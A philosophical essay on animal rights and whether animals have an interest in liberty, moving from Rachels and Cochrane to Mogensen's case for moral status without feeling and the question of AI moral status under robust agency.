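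Even on Rachels's interpretation, the monkey is not a moral agent in the usual sense, because it cannot judge that shocking others is wrong. In a footnote, he suggested that animals might be full moral agents if Philippa Foot was right that morality depends on desires, such as the desire that others not suffer, rather than on a sense of duty. This would change what "moral agent" means more than it would change our view of monkeys.

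### From an interest to a right

Donald VanDeVeer replied to Rachels in the same anthology. In *Defending Animals by Appeal to Rights* (1976), he agreed that people have badly neglected their duties to animals, but denied that Rachels had shown animals to have rights. He argued that an interest in something does not by itself give anyone a right to it. People can suffer from sexual deprivation or illness and so have an interest in avoiding them, but he found it implausible that people have a right not to be sexually deprived or ill.

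These examples count most strongly against a right to have others provide something. Rachels claimed a prima facie right (one that other considerations may outweigh) not to have one's interests needlessly harmed. Nobody owes a lonely man a partner, but someone who locks a married man away from his wife for no reason does seem to violate a right. VanDeVeer also considered this form of the principle and still wanted an argument for it. He pointed out that we might have a strict duty not to make animals suffer without their having a corresponding right.

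He was correct that the principle needs support, but Rachels's method doesn't depend on the principle. Anyone who thinks people have a right to liberty must say what gives them that right, and Rachels can then ask whether the dog has that as well. The method cannot persuade someone who doubts that people have the right.

VanDeVeer also thought the argument about compassion was unnecessary. If having interests is enough for rights, a monkey that lost its compassion through some change in its glands would keep its rights. This is true, but Rachels needed the argument to answer people who think moral freedom is special.

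Rachels argued that if Locke was right that a man owns the acorns he gathers, then a squirrel owns its nuts. VanDeVeer replied that Locke also required people to leave enough, and as good, for others, and he doubted that a squirrel could knowingly meet such conditions. He jokingly asked whether the whale owned Jonah, assuming it had put in the necessary labour. Some rights, then, may depend on understanding what one is doing as well as on doing it. The right to liberty does not seem to be one of them, because a lion can lose its liberty without understanding anything about rights.

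### Is liberty good for a dog in itself?

Cochrane (2009), in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?*, argued that for most animals, liberty is good only for what it brings. He began with people. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, lives happily in a town where everyone else is an actor, without knowing that his life is a television programme. Cochrane also imagined a slave whose upbringing has left her wanting above all to serve her master. Truman enjoys his life and the slave gets what she wants, but most people would say that each is worse off for not being free. Cochrane's explanation is that people can frame, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that someone else has restricted what Truman and the slave can choose. (He follows Regan in calling this capacity Kantian autonomy, although it does not involve willing a law for everyone.)

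Cochrane accepted that many animals have preference autonomy, but he denied that it gives them an interest in liberty for its own sake. A dog with a kind owner is not free, but it can use all the autonomy it has by pursuing food, comfort, company and exercise, whereas a slave cannot use all of hers. Similarly, Cochrane thought that breeding and raising a child to be a gymnast would harm the child even if the training were gentle, but that raising a horse for show-jumping need not harm the horse. He left open whether great apes, whales and dolphins can reflect on their goals, and suggested that we should perhaps assume that confinement harms them.

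If he is right, shutting the gate does not harm the dog as long as it gets an equally good walk elsewhere. Kendrick reached a similar conclusion by distinguishing the freedom to satisfy preferences one has from the ability to satisfy preferences one might have. She argued that only the first has any value for animals, so keeping pets is not like slavery, though in practice it is often wrong for other reasons.

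Cochrane's view still demands a great deal of people. Schmidt (2015) points out in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom* that Cochrane would end most animal experiments and most farming of animals for food, because he holds that animals have rights not to suffer and not to be killed.

Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, replied with the example of Florence, a horse on a nature reserve. A devoted ranger satisfies her desires so efficiently that Florence never chooses anything. If liberty is only a means to satisfaction, her life lacks nothing, and a ranger who chooses better than Florence would is obliged to keep choosing for her. Wilcox thought we would object if a carer treated a man with a severe intellectual disability this way, even though he cannot form a plan of life either. English law partly supports this view, since the Mental Capacity Act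 2005 protects such a person's everyday choices, including unwise ones, unless they would cause significant harm.

Wilcox also denied that people need to reflect to determine the course of their lives. He imagined two people who do whatever they feel like each day, mostly watching television and seeing friends. One could reflect on her life but never does, and the other is unable to. It would be odd to say that only the first determines how her life goes. Wilcox compared the second to a builder without an architect, who makes a building by laying each brick where it seems to fit. Anything that meets Regan's standard can determine the course of its life in this way.

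The comparison shows that an individual's own choices can give their life direction without any plan, but not that making those choices themselves is good for them. That claim depends on the example of Florence. Her case is hard to judge, partly because it's difficult to believe that a horse could live like that without being bored. Wilcox himself suggests that with more freedom she would form more specific desires, for instance to swim in a particular lake, and Cochrane could count those missing pleasures as an ordinary loss of welfare. The man with the disability is a harder case for Cochrane. Cochrane allows paternalism towards people who lack autonomy, so he can be consistent, but he has to accept that a carer who made all the man's choices for him, and made them well, would have taken nothing of value from him.

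Schmidt defended animals' freedom without claiming that it is good in itself. Suppose two people want to teach. One could choose among ten careers, while the other can only teach or do nothing. The first is better placed even if both become teachers, because she may want something else later. A keeper cannot provide everything freedom would bring an animal, because nobody knows in advance what the animal will want. Freedom can therefore be worth protecting as a means even when we can't say exactly what ends it will serve.

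Others went further. Giroux, in *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* (2016), argued that any being capable of agency has an interest in liberty, if liberty means the absence of interference or domination rather than self-government. John Hadley, in *Liberty and valuing sentient life* (2013), appealed to widespread public concern for animals' pain and suffering. But someone can care deeply about a hen's pain without caring whether she is free, so this starting point seems closer to Cochrane's view than to Hadley's.

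Some experiments suggest that animals like to choose and act for themselves. CU Boulder's *Making a political turn in the fight for animal rights* (2026) describes the work of Dayton Martindale, a doctoral student who argues that liberty matters to animals. Animals of many species often ignore a free bowl of food and do a task to get the same food, a behavior scientists call contrafreeloading. Giant pandas were less stressed when they could move between their exhibit and a private enclosure, even if they mostly stayed in the exhibit.

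The pandas fit Schmidt's argument well, because they benefited from an option they seldom used. They don't show that liberty is good in itself, since the benefit was lower stress. Martindale concludes that animals' interest in liberty is fundamental and pervasive whether it is intrinsic or instrumental. A zoo probably doesn't need to settle which it is before deciding whether to leave a door open.

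### Must the preferences be conscious?

Almost everyone in the debate about liberty has been discussing animals that feel. Regan attributed preference autonomy to animals he had already argued were conscious, Wise took practical autonomy to imply consciousness, and Cochrane thought that having and pursuing goals required some conscious experience. But neither Regan's definition nor Rachels's four steps mentions consciousness, and some philosophers use "preference" for any target that helps us predict what a system will do. Anyone who wants to base moral claims on the minimal standard has to decide whether it requires conscious preferences or only preferences in this predictive sense.

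If preferences need not be conscious, the standard may admit machines that feel nothing. A route planner set for Leeds would count as preferring to go there, and a language model would count as preferring to finish its task. Yet it is hard to see how cancelling the journey could wrong the route planner. Requiring preferences to be conscious would exclude unfeeling machines, but then consciousness alone may explain why the remaining agents matter morally. We can test this by considering feeling and acting separately.

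| | Feels | Acts to satisfy preferences | Do we owe it anything for its own sake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog at the gate | yes | yes | yes |
| Paralysed patient who wants the window open | yes | no | yes |
| Route planner | no | only in the thin sense | apparently not |

The answers in the last column match those in the first column, not the second. This suggests that, for Regan's kind of preference, being able to act is not what makes an individual matter. It doesn't prove that agency is irrelevant, because the route planner is at most a very simple agent.

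Agency may still affect what we owe to an individual that matters. Somebody ought to open the window for the patient, while a wolf that wants to roam needs people to leave it alone, and only something that acts can benefit from freedom to act. On this view, feeling makes an individual matter and agency helps determine what it would be wrong to do to it, so the minimal standard would still have a secondary role.

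The dilemma seldom arises for animals. Cochrane quotes the philosopher David DeGrazia's argument that pleasant and unpleasant feelings would have given animals no advantage unless they could do something in response. If so, feeling and acting probably evolved together. Engineers can build a machine that pursues a goal without trying to give it feelings, so machines may act without feeling anything.

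### Respect without welfare

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argued that an agent incapable of feeling anything good or bad could still have moral status. He imagined Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot, and listed conditions that together are enough to make her autonomous. She can decide what to do by rational reflection. Her judgements about what is good or what she ought to do guide her behaviour. These judgements are reasonably accurate and coherent, and she responds to them appropriately. She is competent at finding out the relevant facts about her situation and options. Nobody has manipulated her in a way that bypassed her control over her own mind.

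Mogensen did not claim that autonomy requires all of this. But his conditions are far beyond Regan's, and the dog fails at the first.

Nothing on the list involves emotions, moods, pleasure or pain. Mogensen thought that without any of these, nothing could be good or bad for Artemis, because no one can feel completely indifferent to what is good for her. His conclusion is obvious if welfare consists in pleasure. He argued that it also holds on most other theories, including the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants, once we understand wanting as involving feeling.

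If Mogensen is right, Artemis could have reasons to act even if she has no feelings. Mogensen discussed Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds, although he gets no pleasure from it and sees nothing good in it. The man's disposition to turn on radios does not make his behaviour sensible. Mogensen thought that either a feeling or a belief that something is worth doing could make it sensible, and Artemis has beliefs of this kind. A route planner is more like the radio man, since it plans a route to Leeds without any belief about whether Leeds is worth reaching.

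Mogensen's first argument that we could wrong Artemis starts from how we treat one another. It would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew in amounts too small to taste, even if it made her healthier. It would be just as wrong if she avoided meat for moral reasons rather than for her own good. People therefore owe her some respect for her choices that is separate from concern for her welfare, and Mogensen saw no reason to deny that respect to someone without welfare.

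An opponent can reply that the housemate is different, because the housemate's life can go well or badly. Perhaps respect for choices is owed only to beings with welfare, even if it doesn't aim at their welfare. Mogensen considered a similar suggestion, that autonomy matters only in conscious beings, and worried that it resembles a prejudice. We need to know why interference that wrongs one autonomous agent doesn't wrong another.

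His second argument uses David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, who are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals but never feel pleasure, pain, joy or sorrow. If only welfare mattered, it would be permissible to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry. Chalmers and Mogensen both find that monstrous. Consciousness alone does not seem to explain why, since Mogensen was not sure that a creature fixed to the sea bed, whose entire mental life is a low, muffled tone, would matter more than an unconscious organism growing beside it. Unlike this creature, the Vulcans also have autonomy.

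The Vulcan example is powerful but not entirely reliable. It is hard to imagine someone who has projects and convictions but would not mind at all if those projects came to nothing, so readers may be attributing some feelings to the Vulcans without noticing. The name makes this more likely, because the Vulcans of *Star Trek* have emotions and suppress them.

Mogensen was less certain whether Artemis could be autonomous without being conscious. Some theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the whole mind can use it, or when the mind represents it to itself, and an agent may need such states to reflect on its reasons. He found an argument about justified belief more persuasive. People with blindsight, who have no visual experience in part of their field of view, can often guess correctly what is there, yet they don't seem justified in believing their guesses. If justified belief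 about the world requires experience, and autonomy requires justified belief, then Artemis would have to be conscious to be autonomous, though she might still feel nothing good or bad.

Mogensen's argument does not give simple agents moral weight they would otherwise lack. An animal with preference autonomy in Regan's sense can be pleased or frustrated, so it has welfare and its moral weight does not depend on the argument. The argument does not apply to a machine with preferences only in the thin sense unless the machine can also reflect on what is worth doing.

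### Robust agency and moral caution

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues (2024) described two routes, consciousness and robust agency, by which an AI system might come to deserve moral consideration. They distinguished agency that involves pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions from more demanding kinds that also involve reflecting on those states or rationally assessing them. Whereas Mogensen argued that autonomy without welfare is enough for moral status, they argued that if there is a realistic chance that robust agency is enough, and that some AI systems will soon have it, developers should take seriously now the possibility that such systems will deserve moral consideration.

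Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that robust agency without consciousness is enough for moral status, and a 50 per cent chance that her system has robust agency. If the two are independent and the system is not conscious, the chance that it has moral status through robust agency is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. We take precautions against smaller risks. But the 20 per cent depends heavily on what "robust" means. If robust agency requires only having goals and ways of reaching them, the figure should probably be much lower, because the route planner comes close to qualifying. If robust agency includes reflection on what is worth doing, Mogensen's arguments support a higher figure, but the developer should be less confident that her system qualifies.

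It is also unclear what caution would require. Mogensen points out that someone who needs money for food has a claim on our help that she would not have if she wanted the same money for her church, even if she cared more about the church. Claims on our help depend on welfare, so if an AI system had moral status through agency alone, people might have to avoid interfering with its projects, but they would have no duty to make it comfortable.

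### The case that only sentience matters

Anderson (2005), in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*, divides people who value nonhuman life for its own sake into defenders of animal welfare, animal rights and environmental ethics, who disagree about which characteristics give it that value. Singer belongs to the first group, and his test is the capacity for pleasure and pain. The argument for this test is that we can wrong an individual only by doing something bad for it, and nothing can be bad for something that cannot feel, so we cannot wrong it.

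This accounts for the dog, the newborn and the paralysed patient without relying on what any of them can do. It also explains why switching off a thermostat doesn't wrong it. Mogensen more or less accepts the second step of the argument, since he thinks welfare requires the capacity to feel. He rejects the first because he thinks we can wrong someone without making anything worse for her.

The vegan housemate is the best evidence that he is right about that. She never finds out about the meat and may be healthier for it, but she has still been wronged. Singer, as a utilitarian, would have to explain this by the harm that such deception usually does, which seems to miss what is wrong with it. Someone else who thinks only sentience matters could accept that we owe her honesty for its own sake, but hold that we owe it only to beings that can feel. This position is consistent and fits every case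 we have actually met, but it doesn't explain why a being must be able to feel in order to have a claim that has nothing to do with how it feels.
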